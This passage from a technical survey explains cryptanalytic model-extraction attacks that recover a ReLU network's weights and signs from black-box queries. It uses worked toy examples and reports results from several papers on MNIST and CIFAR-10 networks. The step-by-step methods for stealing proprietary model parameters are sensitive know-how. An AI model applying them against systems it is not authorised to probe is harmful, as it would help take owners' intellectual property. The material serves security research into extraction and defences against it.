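If each weight had an independent 50% chance of being visible at each point, about one weight in a thousand would remain unseen after ten points. Real points are not independent, because some neurons in the previous layer are almost always off. When a random search misses some weights, the attacker recovers them by following the neuron's boundary.

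### Matching with imperfect measurements

Measured values contain small errors, so the attacker has to decide how closely shared entries must agree to count as a match. Carlini and colleagues treat each partial signature as a node in a graph and connect two nodes when enough of their shared entries agree to within about 10^−5. They count each connected group as one neuron. Within a group, they estimate the factor between two partial signatures from the median ratio of their shared entries, or through a third partial signature if that gives a smaller estimated error.

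This rule is weak because it counts agreements and ignores disagreements. For signatures with 784 entries, *Breaking TraintoDefend* reports that ten agreeing entries are enough to connect two signatures, regardless of the other 774. One false connection can also merge two groups, even if nearly all other pairs across them fail the test. The rule made no false connections in four networks with ordinary training and up to 64 neurons per layer, but it failed when the neurons had been trained to resemble one another.

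The paper's replacement fits one factor to all the shared entries by least squares and rejects the match if the remaining difference is too large. It then requires the biases to agree under the same factor, because two neurons can have proportional weights and still switch at different inputs. For instance, a neuron with the value 2x1 − x2 + 6 has the same signature as z1, but its boundary is parallel to z1's and some distance away. An attacker who compared only the weights would treat the two as one neuron.

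### Which layer a point belongs to

The calculation for a given layer gives the right weights only if the critical point belongs to a neuron in that layer. In a network with several hidden layers, the random search returns points from all of them. To find the points from the given layer, Carlini and colleagues proposed running the calculation on every point and looking for results that repeat.

A first-layer neuron has the same incoming weights wherever it switches, so all its critical points give the same signature. At a critical point of a second-layer neuron, the first-layer calculation instead returns a weighted sum of the rows of the first weight matrix, taken over the first-layer neurons that are on at that point. Two such points found at random will almost certainly have different first-layer neurons on, so their signatures will differ. Carlini and colleagues therefore expected many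 signatures from deeper layers that appear only once, and a few from the first layer that repeat.

The same argument applies to deeper layers. Before attacking the second layer, the attacker uses the recovered weights to discard the critical points of first-layer neurons. They then run the second-layer calculation on the remaining points and again keep the results that merge consistently. According to Liu and colleagues, a merged group counts as a neuron of the target layer in the original attack if it contains more than two critical points, and the attack continues until there are as many groups as the layer has neurons.

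In the two-layer toy network, with output 2·ReLU(z3), the first-layer calculation gives the following results.

| Critical point | Neuron that switches | Signature | Bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 5) | z1 | (1, −1/2) | 1/2 |
| (3, 7) | z1 | (1, −1/2) | 1/2 |
| (4/3, 1) | z3 | (1, 0) | −4/3 |
| (0, 5) | z3 | (1, 1) | −5 |
| (0, −2) | z3 | (1, −1/2) | −1 |
| (1, 0) | z3 | (1, −1/2) | −1 |

The two points of z1 give the same result, and the first three points of z3 give three different results, as expected. The last two rows are a counterexample because only z1 is on at both (0, −2) and (1, 0), so the weighted sum is the same there. An attacker who relied only on repeated results would infer a first-layer neuron that does not exist.

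The 2020 argument depends on such coincidences being rare. Liu and colleagues later found that they are not rare in some networks, so points from deeper layers form their own groups. They also found that the equations for w often have no unique solution in deeper layers, which is another cause of wrong signatures.

Carlini and colleagues used another test only when they needed a critical point from which to start following a boundary. If a neuron's boundary bends anywhere other than at the boundaries the attacker has already recovered, the neuron lies deeper than the layer under attack. During the attack on the first layer, any bend shows that the neuron is deeper. From (0, −2), the attacker can continue straight in the direction (1, 2) and find no change of slope at (2, 2), so (0, −2) must belong to a neuron in a deeper layer. In the opposite direction, the boundary of z3 never bends, so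 an attacker who checked only that side would not discover that the neuron is deeper.

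## Deciding the sign of each neuron

After recovering a layer's signatures, the attacker still needs each neuron's sign. The next layer's weights can compensate for the size of the unknown factor, but generally not for a wrong sign, because a neuron with the wrong sign outputs zero wherever the true neuron is active.

An attacker who gets a neuron's sign wrong will use the wrong inputs when solving for the next layer's weights. According to Liu and colleagues, a single wrong sign typically makes signature recovery fail in that next layer. The attacker therefore needs the correct sign of every neuron in a layer before moving on to the next.

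### Moving one neuron at a time

The simplest test is to change one neuron's value while holding all the others in its layer fixed. The output changes if the neuron is on and stays the same if it is off, because the ReLU then blocks the change. The attacker then evaluates the recovered formula at the same input, which should give a positive value if the neuron is on and a negative value if it is off. If the sign is wrong, the attacker negates the weights and the bias. Canales-Martínez and colleagues call this method Freeze.

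In the toy network, the attacker has recovered x1 − x2/2 + 1/2 for the first neuron and x1 + x2 − 2 for the second. At the origin these formulas give 1/2 and −2, and the output is 3. A step of (0.1, −0.1) from the origin changes only the first formula's value. The output rises to 3.9, so the first neuron is on. A step of (0.1, 0.2) from the origin changes only the second formula's value. The output stays at 3, so the second neuron is off. Both signs are right because the formula is positive for the neuron that is on and negative for the one that is off. If the attacker had recovered −x1 − x2 + 2 for the second neuron, the formula would give +2 at the origin even though the neuron is off, and the attacker would have to flip the formula's sign.

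Carlini and colleagues' original version of the test starts at a critical point of the neuron. The attacker looks for one input that raises the neuron's value by a fixed amount and another that lowers it by the same amount, with every other neuron in the layer unchanged. Exactly one of the two inputs gives the same output as the critical point, and that input is on the side where the neuron is off.

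To find a step that moves only one neuron, the attacker solves a system with one equation for each neuron in the layer. In the first layer, this normally works if the network has at least as many inputs as first-layer neurons. For later layers, Carlini and colleagues require the network to be "sufficiently contractive", meaning that for any small change the attacker might want, some input produces it. Making each layer narrower than the one before doesn't guarantee this, because the values that enter a later layer come out of ReLUs and cannot be negative. An attacker can check the condition without any queries by trying to compute a suitable input from the recovered layers.

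### How much control is left in deeper layers

Near a given input, the recovered layers act as a single linear map. Canales-Martínez and colleagues describe this limitation using the space of control, the set of all small changes that this map can produce at the input of the layer under attack. The dimension of this space is the rank of the map, and it is the number of degrees of freedom.

In the two-layer toy network, both first-layer neurons are on at (4/3, 1), and the attacker can change the two inputs of z3 independently, which gives two degrees of freedom. At (0, −2), only z1 is on, and there is one degree of freedom. At (−1, 0), both neurons are off, and there are none.

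Each ReLU layer can reduce the number of degrees of freedom, and no later layer can restore it. If half of the neurons in a layer of width d are on, at most d/2 degrees of freedom are left. The next layer usually removes far fewer, even if half of its neurons are also off, because its weights rotate the space of control before the ReLUs act on it. For example, suppose the space is a line in two dimensions and the next layer sets one coordinate to zero. The line stays one-dimensional unless it is perpendicular to the remaining axis, in which case it collapses to a point. In general, the number of degrees of freedom is close to the smallest number of neurons that are on in any layer so far, although it can be lower.

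Canales-Martínez and colleagues measured how many degrees of freedom remained after each hidden layer of their image classifier, which has 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and ten outputs. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes. Averaged over 10,000 random inputs, the number was 127 after the first hidden layer, 80 after the second, 71 after the third and 68 after each of the remaining five.

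The attacker still has some control in deeper layers, but 68 degrees of freedom are far too few for Freeze, which has to fix the changes in all 256 neurons of a layer at once. Canales-Martínez and colleagues estimate that each layer would have to be about half as wide as the one before for Freeze to keep working. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that almost all interesting networks have at least one layer wider than its input.

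### Trying every combination

For networks where Freeze fails, Carlini and colleagues used exhaustive search. The attacker tests all 2^d possible combinations of signs for a layer of d neurons. They collect one set of critical points and reuse it for every combination, because extracting the next layer from scratch for each test would make the number of queries grow exponentially too.

The attacker finds the points by following the boundary of a single neuron in the next layer. That neuron's value is zero at each point, so the hidden values h that enter it must satisfy w·h + b = 0 with the same weights w and bias b at every point. For each combination of signs, the attacker calculates the resulting hidden values and checks whether any nonzero w fits all of them.

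In the toy network, four critical points of z3 are enough to determine which of the four sign combinations is correct. The table gives the hidden values that each combination implies.

| Signs tried | (0, −2) | (1, 0) | (4/3, 1) | (0, 5) | Fits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| z1, z2 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (8/3, 1/3) | (0, 3) | yes, h1 + h2 − 3 = 0 |
| −z1, z2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1/3) | (4, 3) | no |
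| z1, −z2 | (3, 4) | (3, 1) | (8/3, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| −z1, −z2 | (0, 4) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | no |

Each wrong combination implies the hidden values (0, 0) at some point, which forces the bias to be zero. The other points then force both weights to be zero.

For the last hidden layer, the attacker tests the signs against the network's outputs at a set of inputs, because no later neurons have critical points to test against. For each combination of signs, they use least squares to check whether one set of output weights and one output bias reproduces all of those outputs. The fit for the right combination also gives them the output layer.

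The number of queries grows linearly with the width of the layer, but the computation doubles with every additional neuron. A layer of 20 neurons, as in one of the expansive networks that Carlini and colleagues extracted, has about a million possible combinations of signs. A layer of 256 has 2^256, or about 10^77, which no computer could search. At EUROCRYPT 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues presented three methods that replace this search and run in polynomial time.

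### Solving for all the signs at once

The first of these methods, SOE (for "system of equations"), finds which neurons in a layer are on at one input and infers all their signs from that. The attacker takes a small step from the input and calculates y, the list of changes that the step produces in the layer's values before their ReLUs. They also measure z, the change in the output. The two are related by

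c·y = z,

where c is the unknown list of output coefficients. Each coefficient is the rate at which the output changes with one neuron's value near this input. If the neuron is off, its coefficient is zero. Every step gives one equation in the same unknowns, so d independent steps determine all d coefficients. This takes d + 1 queries, including one at the starting input.

At the origin of the toy network, a step of (0.1, 0) changes both recovered formulas by 0.1 and the output by 0.6. A step of (0, 0.1) changes the formulas by −0.05 and 0.1 and the output by −0.3. The equations are

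0.1·c1 + 0.1·c2 = 0.6 and −0.05·c1 + 0.1·c2 = −0.3,

and their solution is c1 = 6, c2 = 0. The first neuron is on and the second is off, as Freeze found. The true outgoing weight of z1 is 3, and the attacker gets 6 because the recovered formula is half of z1. An unknown factor, whether positive or negative, rescales a coefficient but cannot turn a zero into a nonzero value or the reverse.

Freeze solves for the step, which takes a separate system for every neuron, whereas SOE uses whatever steps are available and solves one system for the whole layer. The space of control limits how many independent equations SOE can get, so its system has a unique solution only if the number of degrees of freedom is at least the width of the layer.

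The first two layers usually meet this condition if the network does not widen there. In the image classifier, a typical input leaves only 127 degrees of freedom for the second layer's 256 neurons. But because the input has 3,072 dimensions and the first layer has only 256 neurons, the attacker can solve for an input that turns on every first-layer neuron, which gives all 256 degrees of freedom. This is generally not possible in later layers.

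A coefficient of zero also does not quite prove that a neuron is off, because later layers can block a neuron that is on. At the origin in the two-layer toy network, z3 is −2, so both first-layer coefficients are zero even though z1 is on. An attacker who gets a flat output has to try another input. Rounding also makes coefficients that should be exactly zero come out slightly different. Canales-Martínez and colleagues used a small threshold to separate these coefficients from the truly nonzero ones, and they expect the distinction to become less clear in deeper networks.

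### Pushing one neuron harder than the rest

For most layers, the attacker cannot hold the other neurons still but can try to move the target neuron more than the others. Canales-Martínez and colleagues call this the Neuron Wiggle. The change in a neuron's value is the dot product of its weights with the change in the layer's input, and it is largest when the two are parallel. The attacker therefore takes the following steps:

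1. Find a critical point of the target neuron.
2. Project the neuron's recovered weights onto the space of control at that point, and scale the result down to a very small size.
3. Use the recovered layers to compute an input step Δ that produces this change.
4. Query the critical point and the inputs Δ to either side of it.

None of this requires the neuron's sign, because negating the weights only reverses the direction of the step.

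Suppose that the recovered sign is right. Adding Δ turns the neuron on, and subtracting it turns the neuron off. Let e_j be the change in the target neuron's value, c_j its output coefficient on the side where it is on, and N the combined effect on the output of all the other neurons in the layer that are on. The output changes to the right and left of the critical point are

R = c_j·e_j + N and L = −N.

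The term c_j·e_j is the signal and N is the noise. If the recovered sign is wrong, the neuron turns on to the left instead, so the signal appears in L. The attacker chooses the side with the larger change in absolute value.

If the signal and the noise have the same sign, they reinforce each other on the side where the neuron is on, and the choice is always correct. If they have opposite signs, they partly cancel. The table shows two cases in which the neuron is actually on to the right.

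| Signal | Noise | Right | Left | Attacker's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | −1 | 3 | 1 | right, correct |
| 4 | −3 | 1 | 3 | left, wrong |

When the signs are opposite, the choice is correct only if the signal is more than twice the size of the noise.

A single critical point can never rule out the wrong answer. If the attacker measures a change of 3 on the right and 1 on the left, the neuron may be on to the right, with a signal of 4 and a noise of −1, or on to the left, with a signal of 4 and a noise of −3. In the second case, the change is 4 − 3 = 1 on the left and 3 on the right. An attacker who chooses the side with the larger change is guessing that the explanation with less noise is correct.

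Canales-Martínez and colleagues make the answer more reliable by repeating the test at 200 critical points of each neuron and taking the majority result. The signal and the noise vary from point to point because the output coefficients depend on which later neurons are on. If the noise is equally likely to reinforce or oppose the signal, each test should be right more than half the time, because it is right whenever the two reinforce each other, and also when they oppose each other but the noise is small. The confidence level is the share of points that give the majority result, from about 0.5 for an even split to 1 when every point gives the same result. If it falls below a threshold, the attacker leaves the sign open and can test more points.

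Each point takes three queries, or 600 per neuron, not counting those used to find the points. If the network has several outputs, the attacker measures the overall size of the change across all of them, which makes an unlucky set of coefficients less likely.

A rough calculation in the paper shows why this works with limited control. In a layer of n neurons whose weights are random unit vectors in n dimensions, an attacker with full control can change the target neuron by 1 while each of the others changes by about 1/√n. The other changes have a combined size of about 1, so this noise is comparable to the signal from the target neuron. With only d degrees of freedom, the signal shrinks to about √(d/n) and the noise stays the same. About 70% of the signal remains with half the degrees of freedom, and about 52% would remain with 68 out of 256, as in the deeper layers of the image classifier.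 The Neuron Wiggle therefore loses accuracy gradually, whereas SOE stops working as soon as the degrees of freedom fall below the layer's width.

By the same reasoning, the method is weak when one layer is much wider than the network's input or its narrowest hidden layer, because the signal may be too small. It is also weak in layers with few neurons, where random weight vectors are less likely to be nearly perpendicular, so a push on one neuron also moves others strongly. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) describes how attackers apply the same idea when they see only class labels and must measure the effect of the push indirectly.

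### The last hidden layer

The majority vote depends on the output coefficients changing between points. In the last hidden layer they don't change, because only a fixed affine map separates that layer from the output. A neuron in this layer with a small outgoing weight produces a weak signal at every critical point, so testing more points does little to help.

The original toy network has only one hidden layer, so it shows the problem. At (1, 1), z2 is zero, z1 is on and the output is 6. A step of ε·(1, 1), parallel to the weights of z2, raises z2 by 2ε and z1 by ε. This changes the output by −4ε through z2 (the signal) and by 3ε through z1 (the noise). The total change is −ε to the right and −3ε to the left, so the attacker chooses the left, where the change is larger, and gets the sign wrong. The same error occurs at every critical point of z2 where z1 is on. Only the points where z1 is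 off give the right answer, so the vote depends on which kind the attacker collects.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues instead use the fact that the coefficients are constant. They divide the second difference at a critical point by the size of the change in the neuron's recovered value, which gives the coefficient regardless of the neuron's orientation. At (1, 1), the second difference for the step ε·(1, 1) is −ε − 3ε = −4ε, and z2 changes by 2ε, so the coefficient is −2.

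Now only the signs and the output bias are missing. Let v_k be the value of neuron k before its ReLU, calculated from the recovered weights, and let s_k be 1 if the recovered sign is right and 0 if it is wrong. The neuron passes on ReLU(v_k) in the first case and ReLU(−v_k) in the second, so

f(x) = Σ c_k·(s_k·ReLU(v_k) + (1 − s_k)·ReLU(−v_k)) + b.

The paper's preprint has s_1 in place of the second s_k, and e_k in place of the coefficient c_k in the sentence before the formula. The corrected equation is linear in the s_k and b, which are its only unknowns, so a layer of d neurons requires d + 1 random inputs.

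Suppose the attacker has recovered z1 correctly but has −z2 in place of z2. The coefficients are 3 and −2. Three inputs give the following equations.

| Input | Recovered values | Output | Equation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 1 and 2 | 3 | 3·s1 − 4·s2 + b = 3 |
| (2, 1) | 4 and −1 | 10 | 12·s1 + 2·s2 + b = 12 |
| (0, 3) | −2 and −1 | −2 | −6·s1 + 2·s2 + b = −6 |

Subtracting the third equation from the second gives s1 = 1, and the first two then give s2 = 0 and b = 0. The attacker therefore keeps the first neuron as it is and flips the second. Once the attacker has a critical point for each of the d neurons, the method takes 4d + 1 queries, including those that determine the coefficients. Carlini and colleagues had to try all 2^d combinations of signs to solve the same problem.

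### Tests on random and trained networks

Canales-Martínez and colleagues first tried the methods on networks with random weights, choosing the biases so that each neuron was on about half the time. The largest network that Carlini and colleagues had extracted had 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 neurons. On a random network of that shape, SOE found all 128 signs in about 7 seconds, and the last-hidden-layer method took about 19 seconds.

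A harder test used a network with 100 inputs, three hidden layers of 200 neurons each, and ten outputs. Freeze and SOE do not work on this network because its hidden layers are wider than its input. Exhaustive search would have to try 2^200 sign combinations per layer. The Neuron Wiggle found every sign in the first two hidden layers, including those where the vote was nearly tied, and took 16 to 19 seconds per neuron. The last-hidden-layer method found all the signs in the third layer in about 36 seconds.

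The main test was on the trained CIFAR-10 classifier. It has about 1.25 million parameters and labels 52.5% of the test images correctly, which is typical of fully connected ReLU networks on this task but far below the best image classifiers. Canales-Martínez and colleagues used different methods for different layers.

| Hidden layers | Method | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | SOE | 16 seconds per layer |
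| 3 to 7 | Neuron Wiggle | 234 seconds per neuron on average |
| 8 | Last-hidden-layer method | 189 seconds for the layer |

Their reported total of 32 minutes on a 256-core computer is a projection. They calculated it by assuming that each core handles one neuron, so that a layer takes about four minutes, and multiplying by eight layers. With the faster methods in layers 1, 2 and 8, the times in the table add up to about 23 minutes. Processing the neurons of the five middle layers one at a time would take about 83 hours.

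SOE and the last-hidden-layer method got every sign right. For comparison, Canales-Martínez and colleagues also ran the Neuron Wiggle on all eight layers, and it got 2,038 of the 2,048 signs right. Three of the ten errors were in layer 7, and the other seven were in layers that the faster methods cover. All ten had low confidence levels. For example, one neuron in layer 7 received 105 votes for the wrong sign and 95 for the right one. Canales-Martínez and colleagues wrote that testing more critical points can fix such errors, but Foerster, Mullins and colleagues later found in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) that for many neurons more points do not raise the confidence.

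In the test, Canales-Martínez and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew every neuron's signature and recovered only the signs, so they did not extract the classifier from queries alone. Their result removes the exponential search from the attack, but it does not show whether the 2020 method can recover the weights of such a deep network.

### Combining votes with equations

Liu and colleagues combine SOE with the Neuron Wiggle to avoid relying on close votes. They first run the Neuron Wiggle on the whole layer, then set up the SOE equations at a chosen input. In most layers these equations have too many unknowns. But if a neuron's sign is already fairly certain, they can calculate whether the neuron is off at that input. If it is off, its coefficient must be zero, which removes one unknown. They start with the neurons that have the clearest votes and remove unknowns until the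 equations have a unique solution, which gives the remaining signs. With 68 degrees of freedom and 256 neurons, they would have to remove 188 unknowns, so they look for an input at which many neurons with clear votes are off.

They can also add equations by moving to neighbouring regions where neurons in earlier layers have switched but the layer under attack and all later layers have the same activation pattern. The coefficients are the same in all of these regions but the attacker's space of control differs, so together the regions can provide more independent equations than any single input. In some layers this is enough to solve for every sign without using the votes.

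Liu and colleagues tested both approaches on a 3072-256(8)-10 CIFAR-10 network, again assuming that the attacker had recovered all preceding layers correctly. They limited the Neuron Wiggle to a million critical points in total, because collecting 200 for every neuron would have taken too many queries. In layers 2 to 8, the Neuron Wiggle alone got 15 signs wrong, while the combined method got none wrong.

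## Numerical precision and how deep complete extractions reach

With exact arithmetic, an attacker could recover each layer in turn until they reached the output. Real attacks use rounded numbers, so each recovered layer is slightly wrong, and the attacker uses it to calculate the next layer's inputs. Carlini and colleagues kept these errors small in networks with up to three hidden layers. Researchers who later tried to extract deeper networks from queries alone found that the signature calculation often fails there for reasons unrelated to rounding.

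### How errors build up

Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, give a bound on how far a copy's internal values can drift from the true ones, once the neurons of the two networks have been matched in order and scale. Let U be the largest possible error in the values leaving one layer, and B the largest possible size of the true values. After the next layer, the error is at most

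‖Â‖·U + ‖Â − A‖·B + ‖b̂ − b‖

Here A and b are the next layer's true weights and biases, and Â and b̂ are the recovered ones. The bars denote the length of a vector, or the most a matrix can stretch one. The first term is the old error passed through the new layer, and the other two are the new layer's own errors. If the recovered matrix can triple the length of a vector, the old error can triple too, even if the new layer's recovered weights are exact.

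Weights recovered for a later layer are usually less accurate than those for earlier layers, because the attacker solves for them with equations whose coefficients come from the layers already recovered. Suppose a second-layer neuron has incoming weights (1, 1), and two small steps in the input change the hidden values by (1, 1) and (1, 1.01) in some tiny unit. The attacker measures changes of 2 and 2.01 in the neuron's input. If an error in the recovered first layer leads the attacker to calculate the second hidden change as (1, 1.0101), the equations give weights of about (1.01, 0.99). An error of 0.01% in the first layer becomes an error of 1% in the second because the two hidden changes are almost parallel.

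Even small errors in the recovered weights can stop the attack. Suppose the first layer's weights are accurate to 10^−6 and the equations for the second layer amplify errors a hundredfold. The second layer's weights are then off by about 10^−4, and the attacker's partial signatures for the third layer may differ by more than the matching tolerance of about 10^−5 even when they belong to the same neuron. A looser tolerance would merge more of these signatures, but it would also merge signatures of different neurons.

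### Correcting a recovered layer

Carlini and colleagues therefore refine each layer before moving on. The first estimate of a neuron's weights comes from small differences between nearly equal outputs, which the attacker then feeds into a system of equations, and both steps lose precision. The attacker can locate the neuron's critical points more accurately than that, so the refinement recalculates the weights from their positions:

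1. Use the recovered weights to calculate inputs at which the neuron should be zero. This takes no queries.
2. Search a short interval around each of these inputs for the place where the neuron really switches.
3. Use the earlier layers, which are already precise, to calculate the hidden values h at each corrected point.
4. Solve w·h + b = 0 for the weights and bias, using at least as many points as the neuron has incoming weights.

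Suppose the attacker has recovered the first neuron of the toy network as x1 − 0.49x2 + 0.5 instead of the exact x1 − 0.5x2 + 0.5. This formula gives critical points at (−0.01, 1) and (0.97, 3). By searching a short distance along x1 from each point, the attacker finds the actual critical points at (0, 1) and (1, 3). With the weight on x1 fixed at 1, the weight w on x2 and the bias b must satisfy w + b = 0 and 1 + 3w + b = 0, so w = −0.5 and b = 0.5.

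A search can also find the wrong neuron. At x2 = 1.6, the formula predicts a switch at x1 = 0.284. The first neuron actually switches at 0.3 and the second at 0.4, so an interval reaching 0.15 to each side of the prediction contains both switches. One wrong point can spoil an ordinary least-squares fit. Shortening the interval removes wrong neurons faster than right ones, so Carlini and colleagues make it so short that about half the searches find nothing usable. They also use a fitting method that tolerates outliers, and if the result is still no better, they keep the old weights.

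The refinement reduced the relative error in a layer's weights from about 2^−15 (roughly 3 in 100,000) to 2^−35 (roughly 3 in 100 billion) or less. But the attacker refines the weights only at the end of each layer, so they still have to merge partial signatures using the less precise values.

Liu and colleagues improve both those rougher numbers and the refinement itself. The first improvement deals with the unknown factors left over from the previous layer. In one network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, the factors in the second hidden layer ranged from 0.56 to 161.71. Equations that mix such large and small quantities amplify errors. They therefore rescale each column so that all its entries lie between −1 and 1, solve the equations, and then undo the rescaling. This made partial weights in the network's third layer about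 ten times as precise and raised the share of critical points that merged from 88.9% to 96.2%.

As a second improvement, Liu and colleagues leave points at almost flat bends out of the refinement. The search formula for a bend divides by the difference between the slopes on its two sides, so if the slopes are nearly equal, a small error in either one moves the calculated point a long way.

### What the 2020 attack achieved

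The table shows the networks that Carlini and colleagues extracted. Each architecture lists the number of inputs, the widths of the hidden layers, and the number of outputs, in that order.

| Architecture | Parameters | Queries | Error on all but 10^−9 of inputs | Worst-case error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 2^19.2 | 2^−28.8 | 2^−27.4 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 2^21.5 | 2^−26.4 | 2^−24.7 |
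| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 2^16.0 | 2^−42.7 | 2^−38.0 |
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | 2^17.1 | 2^−44.6 | 2^−38.7 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 2^17.8 | 2^−31.7 | 2^−23.4 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 2^18.5 | 2^−45.5 | 2^−40.4 |

Extracting the largest network took about three million queries and less than an hour. The attack by Jagielski and colleagues needed fewer than half as many queries on the same architecture, but the output of its copy could be off by about 28. Extracting the 80-40-20-1 network took about 370,000 queries. Of the four networks with more than one hidden layer, the only one with three has by far the largest errors, as expected if errors build up with depth. Depth can't be the only cause, because the two networks with one hidden layer also have larger errors than those with two.

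For the fourth column, Carlini and colleagues compared the copy with the original on a billion random inputs. The error could be larger on inputs they didn't test, and finding the true maximum is NP-hard, so they calculated upper limits on the error in two ways.

One method aligns the recovered weights with the true ones and tracks the largest possible error through the layers. The paper's formula multiplies the error entering a layer by the size of that layer's weight error and adds the bias error, so it misses the error that wrong weights cause even when the input is exact. If a copy of the toy network had correct biases but one slightly wrong weight in the first layer, the formula would give an error bound of zero, because the input contains no error. The bound of Biswas and colleagues avoids this by multiplying the weight error by the size of the values that enter the layer.

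The other method writes both networks as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Once these variables are fixed, everything else is linear. The solver searches for the input where the two networks' outputs differ most. The number of on/off combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so this works only for small networks. The solver is also accurate only to about 10^−10, or 2^−33, so the smaller limits in the last column must come from the first method. If Carlini and colleagues used the formula exactly as printed, those limits may be too low. The results for random inputs don't depend on the formula.

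### Signatures become the slow part

Before 2024, nobody had tested the 2020 signature method together with the polynomial-time sign methods. Foerster and colleagues combined them in one program and ran it on networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They argued that earlier comparisons were unfair, partly because some tests used networks trained on random data and others used networks trained on standard image datasets.

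They made sign recovery up to 14.8 times faster, largely by testing about 15 critical points per neuron instead of the 200 that Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested. For larger networks, sign recovery then took as little as 0.002% of the total time. Recovering signatures took nearly all the rest, so the whole attack became only about 1.2 times faster. The attack extracted an MNIST network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters in 98 minutes, compared with at least 150 minutes before.

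Using fewer points did little harm because extra votes had stopped helping. The confidence of a typical neuron settled after about ten points, and in many networks, using more than 25 points did not increase the number of correct signs. Neurons with the correct sign usually had a confidence above 0.75, while those with the wrong sign averaged 0.64.

A majority vote removes only random errors. For a closely related vote, Biswas and colleagues state that if L votes are independent and each is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ, the majority is wrong with probability at most exp(−2Lγ²). With γ = 0.1 and 200 votes, that is below 2%. But if a neuron's votes are wrong more than half the time, extra votes only make the wrong answer look more certain. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated this by altering the weights of two difficult neurons. When they moved a neuron closer to others in its layer,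 the vote gave the wrong sign with high confidence, and when they moved it away, the vote gave the right one. A push on a neuron also moves neighbours with similar weights, and this happens at every critical point.

According to Liu and colleagues, Foerster and colleagues recommended trying every combination of signs for neurons with a confidence below 0.75. In an MNIST network with eight neurons per layer, three to five neurons in each of layers 3 to 8 fell below that threshold. This search is small, but it doubles in size with each additional uncertain neuron. Liu and colleagues instead combined the votes with equations and recovered every sign in that network.

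The signatures were harder to recover. Foerster and colleagues attacked an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons. In 36 hours of computation, they recovered only six of the 16 neurons in the fourth layer. A separate attempt on the eighth layer recovered none. They had supplied the correct weights of all earlier layers, so accumulated error could not be the reason.

### Too few equations

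One of the two flaws Liu and colleagues found in the signature step is that the equations for a neuron's weights often have more than one solution. An attacker needs as many independent equations as there are visible weights, and each neuron that is on in the previous layer adds one visible weight. But the number of independent equations can't exceed the degrees of freedom, which every earlier layer may have reduced.

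Suppose that at a critical point of a third-layer neuron, two second-layer neurons are on but only one first-layer neuron is. Every small change in the input then moves the two second-layer values in a fixed ratio, say 1 to 2. If the third-layer neuron's weights are (3, 1), every measurement is a multiple of 3·1 + 1·2 = 5, so the weights (5, 0) and (1, 2) fit just as well. A least-squares solver normally returns the solution with the smallest norm, here (1, 2), which looks like an ordinary signature but is wrong. Other critical points with the same activation pattern give the same wrong answer, so the attacker may merge them and treat the result as a confirmed neuron.

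The problem gets worse quickly with depth, because one earlier layer with too few active neurons is enough to cause it. If each earlier layer independently had a 70% chance of having enough active neurons, three layers would all have enough 34% of the time, and seven layers 8% of the time. In the fourth layer of the eight-neuron-wide MNIST network, only about 6% of the critical points gave equations with a unique solution.

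The remedy is to keep all the solutions at each point and look for weights that two points share. Each set of solutions contains the true weights, up to an unknown factor. Suppose the same six neurons in the previous layer are on at two critical points, and each point has only four degrees of freedom. Each set of solutions then has two free dimensions. Matching the two sets involves five unknowns, two for each point and one for the ratio between their factors, and the six shared weights give six equations. With more equations than unknowns, a solution will almost never exist unless both points belong to the same neuron, so the calculation both finds the weights and confirms the match. It made at least 90% of the target layer's critical points usable in this network.

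### Neurons from deeper layers

The other flaw is that critical points of deeper neurons can merge as though they belonged to the layer under attack. In the two-layer toy network, (0, −2) and (1, 0) gave the same first-layer signature, although the neuron that switches at both points is in the second layer. Liu and colleagues show that this happens whenever two critical points of one deeper neuron have the same activation pattern from the target layer up to the layer before that neuron. The layers in between then act as the same matrix at both points, so the two signatures agree on the weights they have in common.

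Carlini and colleagues used a test for deeper neurons, based on where a neuron's boundary bends, only to choose starting points for following a boundary. Liu and colleagues apply it to every critical point. They calculate 100 places where the boundary, if it continues straight, should meet the boundaries of recovered neurons, and query the network to check that its output still bends there. If the bend is missing at any of these places, they treat the point as belonging to a deeper layer, though some deeper points still pass the test.

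After merging, Liu and colleagues therefore filter the groups further. They discard a group if it is less than a tenth the size of the largest one, or if too many points already known to be deep merge with it. The limit is 0.1 deep points per point in the group for networks eight neurons wide and 0.2 for those 16 wide. If at least half of the group's weights are missing, a single deep point merging with it is enough to discard it. These limits come from experience and worked in their networks, but other architectures might need different ones. The filters can also reject a correct group, because a deeper neuron's critical point gives the target neuron's signature when the target is the only active neuron in its layer. Liu and colleagues came across two such target neurons.

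Wider networks have less of this problem because their many neurons divide the input space into smaller regions, so two points rarely share an activation pattern. In a network with 16 hidden layers of 256 neurons, Liu and colleagues collected 100,000 critical points and attacked only the fourth layer. They obtained 189 groups of at least three points, and all but three of the groups belonged to that layer.

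Computation is the obstacle at this width, since the attacker has to compare sets of solutions pair by pair to merge them. Weights calculated from a deeper neuron's critical point tend to vary more, because each one adds up many paths through the layers in between. Liu and colleagues discarded points with unusually high variance, which raised the fourth layer's share of all points from about 12% to as much as 26.5%. They estimated that this would make merging about five times faster, but hardware limits kept them from measuring the speedup.

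### Complete runs on eight hidden layers

With these changes, Liu and colleagues attacked three trained networks from queries alone, using an ordinary desktop processor. Each had eight hidden layers.

| | CIFAR-10, 8 neurons per layer | MNIST, 8 neurons per layer | MNIST, 16 neurons per layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | complete | complete | stopped in layer 7 |
| Time | 19.5 hours | 1.8 hours | – |
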